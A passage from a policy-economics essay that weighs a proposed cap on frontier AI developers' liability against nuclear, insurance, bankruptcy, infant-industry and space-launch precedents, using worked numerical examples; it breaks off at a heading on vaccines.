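| Yearly cost of that capital, if investors want an extra 8% | $40 million | $2 billion |
| Break-even premium per policy | $290,000 | $2.25 million |

The average loss is the same, but the premium is nearly eight times higher because the insurer has to hold much more capital. Many businesses would not pay $2.25 million a year for $25 million of cover. The insurer can offer smaller policies or sell fewer of them, and the low limits on new AI insurance products are consistent with this.

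A cap on the developer's liability would not limit these claims, because the policies belong to its customers. If the law capped the developer's liability at $10 billion, the insurer would still owe $25 billion. The cap could even leave the insurer worse off, because an insurer that has paid a claim can often sue whoever caused the loss, and a cap would reduce what it could recover. This effect might be small where a developer's contracts already limit what a customer can claim, since the insurer normally has no better rights than the customer it paid.

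A cap could help if Congress combined it with exclusive liability, so that injured people could sue only the developer. Customers' insurers would then owe nothing for lawsuits over an accident, and the cap would limit total liability for it, as one does for a reactor accident. This is the best insurance argument for a scheme like Trout's, although most of the benefit to customers' insurers would come from exclusive liability. Those insurers would still have to pay for any of the customers' own losses that their policies covered, such as sales lost while a system was down.

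Congress would also have to define an event. Allen notes that a reactor accident happens at one known site with one regulator, whereas a faulty model could cause harm in thousands of businesses with no common regulator. If a model gave bad medical advice in 500 hospitals over six months, a court might treat that as one event or 500. With a $10 billion cap per event, the developer's maximum liability would be $10 billion if the court counted one event and $5 trillion if it counted 500.

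Insurers could try to pass the risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money and receive regular interest, but they lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. Such bonds work well for hurricanes, which have little effect on share prices. A severe AI accident would probably lower AI share prices, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, so investors would lose money on their bonds and shares at the same time. They would want higher interest to accept that risk, and a cap on liability would not stop the shares from falling.

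### Nobody knows who will have to pay

Courts have rarely decided when a developer is liable for what its model does, so insurers have to predict judges' decisions as well as accidents. Suppose an insurer has sold a developer a $100 million policy and thinks the chance that a court would hold the developer liable for a $5 billion accident is somewhere between 10% and 90%. The insurer's expected payment after such an accident is then between $10 million and $90 million. A $1 billion cap would not change either figure, because the developer would still owe more than the policy limit whenever it lost.

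Insurance cover is also uncertain because, as Fenwick points out, it often depends on how the claimant words the lawsuit. The same hiring system could lead to a claim for faulty software, which a technology policy might cover, or a claim for discrimination, which belongs under employment insurance. If each policy has its own AI exclusion, perhaps none will pay. A liability cap would not change the wording of these policies.

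*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) argues that government reinsurance or indemnity can make the law more predictable and insurance cheaper. But the predictability would come mainly from rules about who pays and when, and Congress could write those rules without a cap.

Trout proposes to address legal uncertainty with no-fault liability for catastrophes. He warns that when the law is vague, insurers can save more by paying for lawyers than by preventing accidents. Some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, because written findings could help prove negligence. By contrast, after states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery also contributed.

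Under no-fault liability, the insurer in the example would expect to pay close to its full $100 million after the accident if the claimants could prove that the model had caused their losses. Premiums would rise, but the insurer would have much less reason to charge extra for legal uncertainty. No-fault liability is therefore the legal change most likely to make developers insurable, even though it would increase what they owe.

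## Who would pay for losses above a cap?

Victims would bear losses above a cap unless their own insurance or Congress compensated them. Even without a cap, they would bear any losses the developer couldn't pay. If insurance fully covered the developer's liability up to the cap, victims would be better off when the cap was higher than the assets they could otherwise collect from the developer, and worse off when it was lower. Anthropic's assets grew so quickly in 2026 that the $200 billion cap Trout used as an example may no longer be high enough to help people harmed by the company.

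### A $1 trillion accident

Suppose a developer is liable for an accident that does $1,000 billion of damage. The table shows what victims would collect if the developer's reachable assets were $131 billion (what Anthropic had on hand before its public offering) or $500 billion. The $200 billion cap comes with compulsory insurance for the whole amount, as Trout proposes. The $16 billion cap is about the size of the cap for nuclear reactors.

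| Rule | Paid, if $131 billion is reachable | Unpaid | Paid, if $500 billion is reachable | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance | $131 billion | $869 billion | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| $200 billion cap, fully insured | $200 billion | $800 billion | $200 billion | $800 billion |
| $16 billion cap | $16 billion | $984 billion | $16 billion | $984 billion |
| $200 billion of compulsory insurance, no cap | $331 billion | $669 billion | $700 billion | $300 billion |

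Under the insured $200 billion cap, victims would collect $69 billion more than they otherwise would from the poorer developer, but $300 billion less from the richer one. The $16 billion cap would leave almost all losses unpaid in both cases.

The bottom row shows that the $69 billion gain comes from the insurance. If Congress required the same insurance without a cap, victims of the poorer developer would collect the $200 billion and then the developer's own $131 billion. Under the cap, the developer keeps that $131 billion.

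These figures also depend on someone being willing to sell the insurance. If a developer with $131 billion could buy only $300 million of cover, the amount OpenAI reportedly has, its victims would collect about $131 billion with or without a $200 billion cap.

Defenders of the nuclear cap make a similar comparison. *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, reports that Stanford economist Geoffrey Rothwell concluded that the Price-Anderson Act protects the public better than ordinary law would. The industry pool can raise more money than many reactor owners could, but a large enough accident would still exhaust it. Earth Track, which criticizes energy subsidies, calculates that even the lowest official estimate of Japan's costs from the Fukushima accident is more than 15 times the most the American pool could raise.

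### Is $200 billion still more than a developer could pay?

Trout's defence of his cap depends on lawmakers setting it "well above the expected solvency" of developers. A $200 billion cap would meet that condition only for a developer from which claimants could collect much less than $200 billion.

A company's market value is a poor guide to how much it could pay after a disaster, because the disaster would reduce that value. Anthropic's market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion on its first day of trading (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

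Anthropic's prospectus showed $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, while Mowshowitz put the total on hand at $131 billion. The company then received about $79 billion from its public offering, before fees, which brings the total to between $200 billion and $210 billion. Anthropic's cash alone had therefore roughly reached Trout's figure.

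Claimants could also recover something from the business itself, by selling it or taking it over in bankruptcy. At the offering price, investors valued everything other than the cash at about $1.3 trillion. If an accident destroyed 80% of that value, the remaining $260 billion and the cash would give creditors about $460 billion.

But victims would have to share it. In an American bankruptcy, people with tort claims usually rank equally with suppliers and other creditors who have no collateral, and each group receives the same fraction of what it is owed. Tully counts seven computing contracts worth $630 billion, of which 70%, or $441 billion, can't be cancelled. If suppliers claimed all $441 billion and victims claimed $1,000 billion, victims would receive 69 cents of every dollar available. (Suppliers would probably claim less, because they could rent the computers to someone else.)

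| What survives the accident | Available to creditors | Victims' share if suppliers claim nothing | Victims' share if suppliers claim $441 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | $205 billion | $205 billion | $142 billion |
| Cash and a fifth of the business | $465 billion | $465 billion | $323 billion |

A $200 billion cap would therefore help victims of an Anthropic accident if the accident destroyed the business and suppliers claimed a large share of the cash, but hurt them if a fifth of the business survived. The same cap would be harder to justify for Google, because without it claimants might also collect from Google's advertising and cloud businesses.

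Lawmakers could keep Trout's principle by tying the cap to each developer's assets instead of fixing a sum. But a cap at twice $465 billion would require the developer to have $930 billion of insurance, about 3,000 times what OpenAI reportedly has. As developers grow richer, it becomes harder to set a cap that is higher than their assets but low enough to insure.

### The judgment-proof problem

A developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause also has less reason to prevent it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the standard account of this effect. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

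Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, draws two conclusions from this. First, an electric company with $100 million in assets might build a reactor that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it counts only the $100 million it could lose. Second, once it has built the reactor, the company may spend too little on safety. Under strict liability, a firm with very few assets takes no care, and it takes more care as its assets grow.

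Under a negligence rule, taking reasonable care removes a firm's whole liability instead of just making an accident less likely. Shavell shows that this stronger incentive can make a firm take reasonable care even when its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, but a firm whose assets are too small will ignore the standard.

Such firms buy little insurance voluntarily for the same reason. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for damages they could not have paid themselves. For a developer with $131 billion facing a $1 trillion accident, the share would be 87%.

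Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that requiring firms to carry liability insurance tends to make them more careful if insurers can observe how careful they are, and less careful if insurers can't. An insurer that can check a developer's safety testing can charge less when the testing is good. If it charges every developer the same, they lose that financial reason to test. Trout expects insurers to monitor developers closely, as nuclear insurers do when they send specialist engineers to inspect reactors.

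A cap limits what a rich firm could lose, just as a lack of assets limits what a poor one could lose.

### How much safety would a developer buy?

To see how large this effect could be, suppose a developer spends x billion dollars a year on safety and the yearly chance of the $1,000 billion accident is 0.01/(1 + x). The chance is 1% if the developer spends nothing, 0.5% if it spends $1 billion and 0.25% if it spends $3 billion, so each extra billion reduces the chance by less than the one before.

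Let D be the most, in billions of dollars, that the accident could make the developer pay. It chooses x to minimize its total yearly cost:

x + 0.01D/(1 + x)

The first term is the safety budget and the second is the average yearly bill for damages. The developer should keep adding to the budget until another dollar spent on safety saves only one dollar in damages. That happens when (1 + x)² = 0.01D, so the best budget is x = √(0.01D) − 1. If D is below 100, the formula gives a negative number, so even the first dollar isn't worth spending.

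| Most the developer could pay (D) | An example | Yearly safety budget | Yearly chance of the accident | Yearly cost to society (safety plus average damage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | A firm that could pay for everything | $2.16 billion | 0.32% | $5.3 billion |
| $500 billion | No cap, $500 billion reachable | $1.24 billion | 0.45% | $5.7 billion |
| $200 billion | Trout's cap, with premiums that reflect safety | $0.41 billion | 0.71% | $7.5 billion |
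| $131 billion | No cap, $131 billion reachable | $0.14 billion | 0.87% | $8.9 billion |
| $16 billion | A cap of the nuclear size | nothing | 1.00% | $10.0 billion |

The insured $200 billion cap makes the poorer developer safer and the richer one more dangerous. It saves the richer developer, which has $500 billion, about $1.6 billion a year but raises the average loss other people bear by $3.4 billion. They lose more than the developer gains because they receive less compensation per accident and accidents happen more often.

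The table assumes strict liability. Suppose instead that the rule is negligence, and courts require developers to spend $2.16 billion a year on care, the amount that would be best for society. A developer that spends this much owes nothing, so it will meet the standard if carelessness would cost it more than $2.16 billion a year. In this model, that is true whenever D is above $250 billion. A developer with $500 billion would therefore meet the standard without a cap, but with a $200 billion cap it would save money by cutting its spending on care to $0.41 billion. This result depends on courts knowing the right standard and being able to tell whether a developer met it, which would be hard with frontier AI.

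A cap can also weaken a developer's incentive to limit an accident that has already begun. In *Capping Environmental Liability*, a study of Canadian and American reactors, Heyes and Liston-Heyes point out that an operator owes nothing for damage beyond the cap. If an AI agent had already done $16 billion of damage and its developer's liability was capped at $16 billion, shutting the agent down an hour sooner would not reduce what the developer owed. Insolvency has the same effect once the damage exceeds a firm's assets.

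The model leaves out regulation and an operator's own losses, the other reasons for care that the Supreme Court relied on. The economist Anthony Heyes, in the magazine Regulation (2002), doubted that these were enough for reactors. An operator's own losses would be far below the $100 billion of damage that a worst-case accident could do. Heyes was also sceptical of relying on regulators, and he quotes an economist's testimony from a court case over Canada's nuclear cap. The economist said an internal memo showed that the utility Ontario Hydro still had discretion over safety despite regulation and looked for alternatives to spending more on it.

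### Does care respond to very large liabilities?

Trout replies that safety spending would change little if liability rose far above $200 billion. In the model above, however, raising D from $200 billion to $1,000 billion increases the safety budget more than fivefold and cuts the chance of an accident by more than half.

His claim would hold if developers had a few cheap and effective precautions and almost nothing useful to buy after that. Suppose the yearly chance of the accident is instead 0.003 + 0.007e^(−10x). It still starts at 1%, but falls very quickly and never goes below 0.3%.

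| Most the developer could pay | Budget, gradual curve | Chance, gradual curve | Budget, flattening curve | Chance, flattening curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $16 billion | nothing | 1.00% | $0.01 billion | 0.93% |
| $200 billion | $0.41 billion | 0.71% | $0.26 billion | 0.35% |
| $500 billion | $1.24 billion | 0.45% | $0.36 billion | 0.32% |
| $1,000 billion | $2.16 billion | 0.32% | $0.42 billion | 0.31% |

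On the flattening curve, a $200 billion cap does little harm to safety, as Trout expects. Raising the cap from $200 billion to $1,000 billion would still be worthwhile, because about $0.16 billion of extra safety spending would prevent $0.4 billion of damage in an average year. A $16 billion cap is bad on both curves because it leaves the developer with almost no reason to buy even the cheap precautions. Trout's reply therefore supports only very high caps.

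Nobody has measured which curve is more accurate. A developer that had finished every known test might have no known way to reduce the risk further except delay. But it could fund research into better tests, and if that research succeeded, the risk would keep falling as the developer spent more.

A cap also affects whether a developer releases a model. On the gradual curve, the developer's yearly cost for safety and damages is $1.8 billion with a $200 billion cap, compared with $3.5 billion if it could lose $500 billion. If the model earned $3 billion a year, the developer would release it only with the cap. Society would bear an average cost of $7.5 billion a year, so the release would be a mistake unless people other than the developer gained at least $4.5 billion a year from it.

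### What the nuclear cap was worth

Economists call a cap an implicit subsidy because it spares the company from buying insurance for its full liability, even though the government pays the company nothing. Some defenders of the nuclear cap have replied that there is no subsidy until the losses from an accident exceed the cap. Heyes answers that if the government paid for his car insurance, it would be helping him whether or not he crashed.

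Estimates of the subsidy's size differ by a factor of thousands. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, made the first. They had two facts to work from:

- Operators paid about $400,000 a year for the first $160 million of insurance, of which Dubin and Rothwell took $280,000 to be the insurers' average losses.
- The NRC put the chance of a worst-case accident, with $10 billion of damage, at 0.8 in a million per reactor per year.

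They fitted a smooth curve to both facts, used it to estimate the likelihood of accidents of every size, and added up the average damage above the cap. The subsidy came to $60 million per reactor per year under the $560 million cap and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) found that Dubin and Rothwell had wrongly assumed that insurers paid only for accidents whose total damage was below $160 million. In fact, insurers paid for the first $160 million of damage from any accident. After a $1 billion accident, for example, they would owe $160 million instead of nothing. The $280,000 therefore had to cover large accidents too, so accidents must be less likely than Dubin and Rothwell had thought. This correction reduced the estimates to $13.3 million and $2.3 million.

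A rough check supports the correction. If insurers lose an average of $280,000 a year, they can expect to pay out a full $160 million at most about once in 570 years. Even if every one of those accidents did $10 billion of damage, the average loss above the $560 million cap would be $16.5 million a year, well below the original figure of $60 million.

The corrected figure of $13.3 million is also suspiciously close to the ceiling, which assumes that every large accident is a worst-case one. In the doctoral dissertation *The Economics of Nuclear Power*, Horst (2006) found that this was because both studies had left a term out of the formula for the probability of each amount of damage. The term gets smaller as damage increases, so leaving it out made large accidents look much too likely. When Horst restored it, the estimated subsidy fell to about $33,000 under the old cap and $3,000 under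 the new one.

Horst did not think the repaired method was reliable either. It implied a 6.8% chance each year that a given reactor would cause more than $1 million of damage outside the plant, which is far higher than the industry's record suggests. He also showed that for some curves of this kind, the average loss is infinite unless the analyst assumes a limit on how large an accident can be.

In *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a $10 billion liability cap amounted to a subsidy of about $600,000 per reactor per year, or less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant. It based this estimate on engineering studies instead of insurance premiums. It took the odds of fatal accidents from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of a plant in Virginia, and the injuries and property damage from a simulated radioactive release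 near Philadelphia. It counted each death as $5 million of liability and each injury as $2.5 million.

The numbers in that study are inconsistent. Its estimated rate of three $500 billion accidents in 100 million years works out to an average of $15,000 a year, a fortieth of the stated $600,000. The Congressional Budget Office warned readers not to treat its estimate as precise.

| Estimate | Yearly subsidy per reactor, $560 million cap | Yearly subsidy per reactor, higher cap |
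|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell | $60 million | $22 million (about $7 billion cap) |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes | $13.3 million | $2.3 million (about $7 billion cap) |
| Horst, after restoring the missing term | $33,000 | $3,000 (about $7 billion cap) |
| Congressional Budget Office | not estimated | $600,000 ($10 billion cap) |

Mistakes explain much of the spread, but the results also depend heavily on the assumed worst case. When Heyes and Liston-Heyes applied their method to a Canadian reactor, the subsidy rose from 0.67 million to 164 million Canadian dollars a year as they raised the worst case from $1 billion to $100 billion. (The missing term probably inflates these figures too.)

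Writing later in *Regulation*, Heyes called both academic estimates, including his own, "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". The method assumes that insurers know the true odds and reveal them through their prices, but he thought insurers and economists were equally ignorant. He guessed that the figure was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, or between $39 million and $2.4 billion a year for a reactor producing 1,000 megawatts 90% of the time.

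The estimates also compare the capped operator with one insured for all the damage it could do, which is a questionable baseline. Horst points out that the real alternative to the Price-Anderson Act is ordinary bankruptcy. An operator with $3 billion in assets gains nothing from a $10 billion cap if it would go bankrupt at $3 billion anyway. Part of what economists have called the Price-Anderson subsidy therefore comes from company law and would remain if Congress repealed the cap.

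An estimate for AI would be even less certain than one for reactors, which had insurance prices and engineering studies. AI developers have neither for large accidents. Suppose an accident causes $1 trillion in damage and the developer has $500 billion in reachable assets. Without a cap, it would pay the full $500 billion and go bankrupt. A $200 billion cap would save it $300 billion. The expected saving is $300 million a year if the yearly chance of the accident is 0.1%, and $3 billion a year if it is 1%.

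### Fairness to people who gain nothing

Even if a cap increased society's total wealth, it could be unfair to the people it left uncompensated. Someone who uses an AI model can weigh its benefits against its risks and accept limits on the developer's liability in return for a lower price, but a hospital patient harmed when a stranger uses the model in a cyberattack never had that choice. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, a response to a draft Californian report on AI policy, that the case for liability is especially strong for harm to outsiders because they can't negotiate with the developer. Weil and Arnold think the case is also especially strong for extreme risks.

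Trout accepts a similar principle when he argues for strict liability. He cites work based on the legal scholar George Fletcher's idea that people should pay for harm when they impose far more risk on others than others impose on them. Two drivers endanger each other about equally, but the patient does nothing to endanger the AI developer. This principle supports strict liability but doesn't justify capping it at $200 billion. If the developer owes the patient compensation because only the developer imposed a risk, it still owes that compensation when the accident also hurts a million other people.

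The counter-argument builds on Trout's point about outside benefits. If AI lowers prices or helps find new medicines even for people who never buy it, perhaps the public should carry some of the risk.

A cap is a poor way to share the risk of an AI accident. Suppose 300 million Americans each gain $1,000 from AI, and an accident then leaves a million of them with $800 billion of uncompensated losses. Each victim loses $800,000 on average, far more than the $1,000 they gained. If taxpayers covered the losses, it would cost about $2,700 per American. Shared benefits are therefore a reason for the public to compensate victims, but a cap does not ensure that this happens. Victims in other countries would have even less protection, since they can't vote for the members of Congress who would decide whether to pay them.

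A cap is also an imprecise way to reward a company for benefiting the public. Nuclear reactors produce power without emitting carbon dioxide, and the Congressional Budget Office considered whether limited liability and other subsidies could be seen as payment for that. It concluded that they were less efficient than charging polluters for their emissions. A cap on AI liability would be similarly imprecise, because it would be worth most to the developers with the most dangerous models, whether or not those models benefited the public.

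The nuclear industry could also argue that its main competitors imposed costs on other people too, a defence that AI developers would find harder to use. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite an estimate that Ontario's coal plants did 3.5 cents of damage to outsiders per kilowatt-hour, while their own estimate of the uncompensated accident damage from a reactor was typically below 1 cent. Removing the nuclear subsidy while coal plants still polluted for free might have led utilities to choose the more harmful fuel. Supporters of a cap on AI liability would have to show that, without it, people would use something that does more uncompensated harm.

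## Do frontier AI developers qualify as an infant industry?

The largest frontier AI developers do not fit the usual definition of an infant industry. They are ahead of most foreign rivals, and investors are already paying for their early losses. Developers that publish their models have a better claim to public help. So do AI insurers, although a cap would do little for them. American experience with space launch suggests that temporary protection would be hard to end.

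### Three tests from trade economics

Economists developed the infant-industry argument to decide when a country should protect its own producers with a tariff on imports. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848). He thought one country often makes a product better than another only because it started earlier. A newcomer might eventually do just as well, but nobody would build a factory knowing it would lose money while its workers learned the trade. A tariff could support the industry during that period. Mill accepted such a tariff only if there was good reason to expect the industry to manage without it later.

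In 1891, the Irish economist Charles Francis Bastable added the condition that the industry's total benefits must exceed the total cost of protecting it, as *When and How Should Infant Industries Be Protected?* (Melitz, 2005) summarizes it. An industry could learn to survive without protection and still fail this test, because it might never repay what consumers had spent on it.

In a 1960 article, *The Mill-Bastable Infant-Industry Dogma*, the economist Murray Kemp argued that an industry could meet both conditions and still need no help. If a firm keeps the benefits of what it learns, its later profits repay its early losses, so investors have reason to fund it. Protection makes sense only if competitors also learn from the pioneer without paying. Mill had come close to this argument when he wrote that investors would not ruin themselves to benefit "their successors". The philosopher Henry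 Sidgwick had also come close in *The Principles of Political Economy*, where he observed that an industry could repay a whole community without repaying its first investors.

Suppose a tariff on solar panels costs a country's consumers $100 million a year for five years. Mill would ask whether local factories could match foreign prices in year six. Bastable would require later gains of more than $500 million. Kemp would point out that if one company could keep those gains, it could borrow the $500 million and would not need the tariff.

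### How a cap differs from a tariff

A tariff raises prices at once, so buyers notice it and economists can measure it. A liability cap costs the public nothing until there is an accident, when the victims bear any losses above the cap. Suppose a developer able to pay for a $1 trillion accident has a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, and Congress caps its liability at $200 billion. Victims' uncompensated losses would average $800 million a year. But there is a 98% chance that no such accident would happen in the next 20 years, and the cap's supporters could describe it as free throughout that time.

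A cap also tends to become more valuable as a firm grows, whereas an infant industry needs support that shrinks as it matures. In Melitz's model, the best subsidy is never larger than the gap between an industry's present costs and its eventual costs. If a product costs $100 to make now and will cost $60 once producers have gained experience, the subsidy should start at no more than $40 and fall to zero. The table shows how much a cap without compulsory insurance would save firms of different sizes after a $1 trillion accident. The largest firm has $465 billion in reachable assets, which is the earlier estimate for Anthropic if a fifth of its business survived.

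| Reachable assets | Saved by a $10 billion cap | Saved by a $200 billion cap |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $50 billion | $40 billion | nothing |
| $465 billion | $455 billion | $265 billion |

### How the largest developers do on each test

**Mill's test.** OpenAI and Anthropic already survive without a liability cap, and together they lined up about $280 billion in funding in 2026. They still depend on investors, and Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter, but liability did not cause that loss, so a cap would not have removed it.

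A defender of the cap could answer that developers are surviving only because no catastrophe has happened yet, and that they need protection until insurers can price the risk of one. To meet Mill's condition, there would then have to be good reason to expect that insurers will learn to price it. Nuclear reactor designs changed slowly, so decades of operation produced a useful safety record. AI changes much faster, so a good record for one model is weaker evidence about the next. If the possible losses grow faster than insurers' knowledge, the industry may always need protection.

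**Bastable's test.** The earlier model of safety spending gives a rough estimate of the cap's cost. For a developer with $500 billion in reachable assets, a $200 billion cap raised society's yearly cost of safety and accidents from $5.7 billion to $7.5 billion, an increase of $18 billion over ten years. Suppose AI provides $100 billion a year in benefits to people who don't pay for it. If the cap made all of those benefits arrive three months sooner, it would be worth $25 billion and would pass the test. If they arrived only two months sooner, it would be worth about $17 billion and would narrowly fail.

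Whether frontier AI developers qualify as an infant industry depends on how much a liability cap would speed up AI development, not on how valuable AI is. Benefits that would have arrived just as soon without a cap don't count in its favor. In late 2026 Anthropic was short of computing power rather than cash, so a cap would probably have sped up its AI development very little.

The AI industry has the spillovers that Kemp's test requires, because developers learn from one another. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most language models, in 2017, and OpenAI and Anthropic built businesses on it. Staff also take what they know with them when they change employers. But these spillovers have not stopped investors from funding the pioneers, presumably because investors expect the pioneers to keep enough of the gains to profit.

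Even if spillovers were holding back investment, a liability cap would be a poor remedy, because it would help a developer that published all its research no more than one that kept everything secret. Melitz notes an older argument that governments should consider policies aimed directly at creating and spreading knowledge. For AI, that could mean paying developers to publish their safety research.

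### The best case for protection

As Trout argues, benefits to people who never pay for AI are a reason for public support. This argument for protecting large developers is consistent with the fundraising figures, because a well-funded industry can still be smaller than it should be. But it supports a lasting subsidy rather than temporary protection for an infant industry, because developers will be underpaid for as long as those benefits go to outsiders.

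Some Republican senators worry about losing to China. Mill treated national defence as a separate exception to free trade. He thought England's old Navigation Laws, which favoured English ships over Dutch ones, had been "economically disadvantageous" but politically sensible, because the country needed sailors for its navy. He also thought the reason for the laws had disappeared once English ships could compete on cost.

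American AI developers resemble the established Dutch shippers, since they started early and others are trying to catch up. A liability cap is also poorly suited to protecting them against foreign rivals. Unless Congress excluded foreign firms, a Chinese developer sued in an American court could use the same cap, and a European court applying European law could still order an American developer to pay in full. In 2026 there was little sign that liability at home was slowing American firms down.

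The fear that liability delays safer products deserves more weight. Trout cites legal scholars who raise it but are unsure how serious it is. Suppose doctors miss five cancers in every 1,000 scans, an AI system misses two, and each missed cancer does $1 million of harm. Switching to AI would prevent $3 million of harm per 1,000 scans. But if doctors pay only for careless mistakes while the developer is strictly liable, the developer could owe $2 million and careful doctors nothing, so the developer might keep the safer product off the market.

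A $200 billion cap would not help, because the developer would still owe the $2 million. Lawmakers could instead hold doctors and AI systems to the same standard, or pay patients from a common fund. The argument is strong for everyday errors by useful products, but it gives little support to capping liability for catastrophes.

### Small developers, open-weight models and insurers

Small developers look more like an infant industry. But a $200 billion cap would not help the $2 billion start-up in the earlier example, and a cap low enough to help it would leave most victims of a large accident unpaid.

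A high cap could hurt small developers if it came with compulsory insurance for the full amount. At $1 per $1,000 of cover, $200 billion of insurance would cost $200 million a year. That is about 0.3% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but a tenth of the start-up's value. Even if insurers judged the start-up to be ten times safer, the premium would take 1% of its value each year. Of the two, only Anthropic would have enough assets to gain from the cap. The scheme would therefore favour incumbents unless the law scaled the required insurance to the danger of each developer's models.

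Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have the best claim to be an infant industry under Kemp's test. Other companies can study and adapt these models for free, so people who never pay the developer get much of the benefit.

Open-weight developers do badly on Mill's test. A developer that earns nothing from downloads will not be able to afford more insurance just because its downloads grow, so it would probably need protection for as long as it gave its models away. Congress might decide that open models are worth a permanent subsidy, but the victims of misuse would pay for it. A cap for every open model would protect very large developers, such as Meta and Google, as well as university laboratories.

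The AI insurance market may best fit the definition of an infant industry. Insurers are new to the risk, and many are excluding it from ordinary policies while they work out how to price it. Trout explains that one insurer's safety research benefits its competitors, and that customers and rivals can copy its safety advice, so each insurer has less reason to invest in either. Kemp's argument concerns spillovers of this kind.

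But Trout expects insurers to solve much of this problem themselves by pooling their capacity, as they did for nuclear reactors. A pool that covers every developer keeps the benefit of its own research, so by Kemp's reasoning it should be willing to pay for that research. Insurers may therefore need help mainly to get started, for instance with shared accident data and a clear definition of what they cover. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on liability for AI harms that cross borders, warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable "AI incident". A cap on developers' liability would not settle those disputes or supply the data.

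### Space launch: temporary protection since 1988

American rocket companies have had temporary protection from very large claims since 1988. The law divides the cost of an accident that hurts outsiders into three layers, which GAO's *Commercial Space Launches* (2012) describes:

1. The launch company buys insurance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches, sets the amount for each one, up to $500 million. In 2012 the average was about $99 million.
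2. The federal government may pay the next $1.5 billion, adjusted for inflation since the law began. That came to about $2.7 billion in 2012, and GAO's *Commercial Space Launch Insurance* estimated it at $3.1 billion in 2017. Congress has to vote the money first.
3. The company owes anything above that.

If a launch with $99 million of insurance had done $5 billion of damage in 2012, insurers would have paid $99 million, the government up to $2.7 billion and the company about $2.2 billion. This is an indemnity for the middle layer of losses rather than a true cap, because the company is liable again for losses above that layer. It treats victims better than a cap does, as long as Congress approves the money and the company can pay its share.

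Like a cap, the indemnity has no visible cost before an accident. GAO found that the government would record no obligation in its budget until Congress voted to pay. As of 2012, no claim anywhere had been large enough to reach the portion a government covers.

The launch industry argued that it needed the indemnity to compete with foreign companies, and for years this was a good argument. China, France and Russia promised unlimited government cover above their launch companies' own insurance. Unlike today's AI developers, American launch companies were behind their competitors. They made only 17% of the world's commercial launches from 2002 to 2011, and none in 2011.

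American launch companies later caught up and took the lead. They made 154 launches in 2024, nearly 60% of the worldwide total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025). SpaceX made about five of every six American launches. By 2026 the company was seeking a valuation of $1.75 trillion, although it had lost $4.9 billion the year before, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

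The indemnity can't explain much of this, because it was also in force while the American share was collapsing. Government orders probably mattered more. Federal law generally requires agencies to buy launches from American companies, and launches of US government satellites accounted for 22% of the industry's worldwide revenue in 2024.

Congress kept renewing the indemnity through both the decline and the recovery. A five-year extension in 2004 was the fourth, according to Satellite Today's *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years* (2004). Shorter renewals followed, which Resources' *Space Launch Risk Redux* called "a new annual rite of winter". A 2015 law extended the indemnity to September 2025, and the defence act of December 2024 extended it to September 2028, according to SpaceNews's report on the final text. The arrangement will then be 40 years old. Mill's limit for protecting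 an infant industry was ten years or "at the very most, twenty", and he wanted the protection to shrink before it ended, according to a letter reprinted in Bonar's *John Stuart Mill on Infant Industries*.

The government's layer did not shrink as the industry grew, even though insurers could have taken on more of the risk. In 2012 they were willing to sell about $500 million of cover per launch, five times the average requirement, for around 1% of that amount or less. At that rate, raising the requirement from $100 million to $500 million would have cost a company roughly $4 million more per launch. Insurers warned that one large loss could quickly raise prices and reduce the cover available.

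Launch companies have since asked to insure less. They must insure against losses with more than a one in 10 million chance of happening. *Part 440 Financial Responsibility* (2024), an industry committee's report to the FAA, proposed changing that threshold to one in a million. Companies would no longer have to insure against rarer accidents, and the government's layer of coverage would start at a lower amount. The committee also wanted to keep valuing each casualty at $3 million, the figure the FAA had used since 1988.

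The committee reasonably argued that requiring $300 million to $400 million of cover for every launch would probably be impossible in a much busier industry, and that the protection had encouraged many new companies to enter. Ending it might hurt those companies more than SpaceX. But the same argument could be made for as long as new companies keep entering the industry.

Government cover for space launches may also have slowed insurers' learning about launch risks. One expert told GAO that nobody had built good computer models of launch accidents because the government was covering the largest losses. The FAA adopted the insurance industry's modelling methods in 2016 with the indemnity still in place, so the cover did not prevent all progress. Even so, a government that covered AI catastrophes could give insurers less reason to study them.

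Mill eventually gave up on temporary tariffs for a similar reason. In an 1869 letter reprinted in The Spectator's *Mill on Infant Industries* (1911), he still thought his theory was right, but he had seen protection "perpetuating itself through the private interests it enlists" and now preferred other forms of public help. The nuclear cap was also extended, from an initial ten years to 2065. The beneficiaries of an AI cap would start out far richer than those in either industry and would have more to spend on keeping it.

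### Vaccines: keeping existing makers in the market

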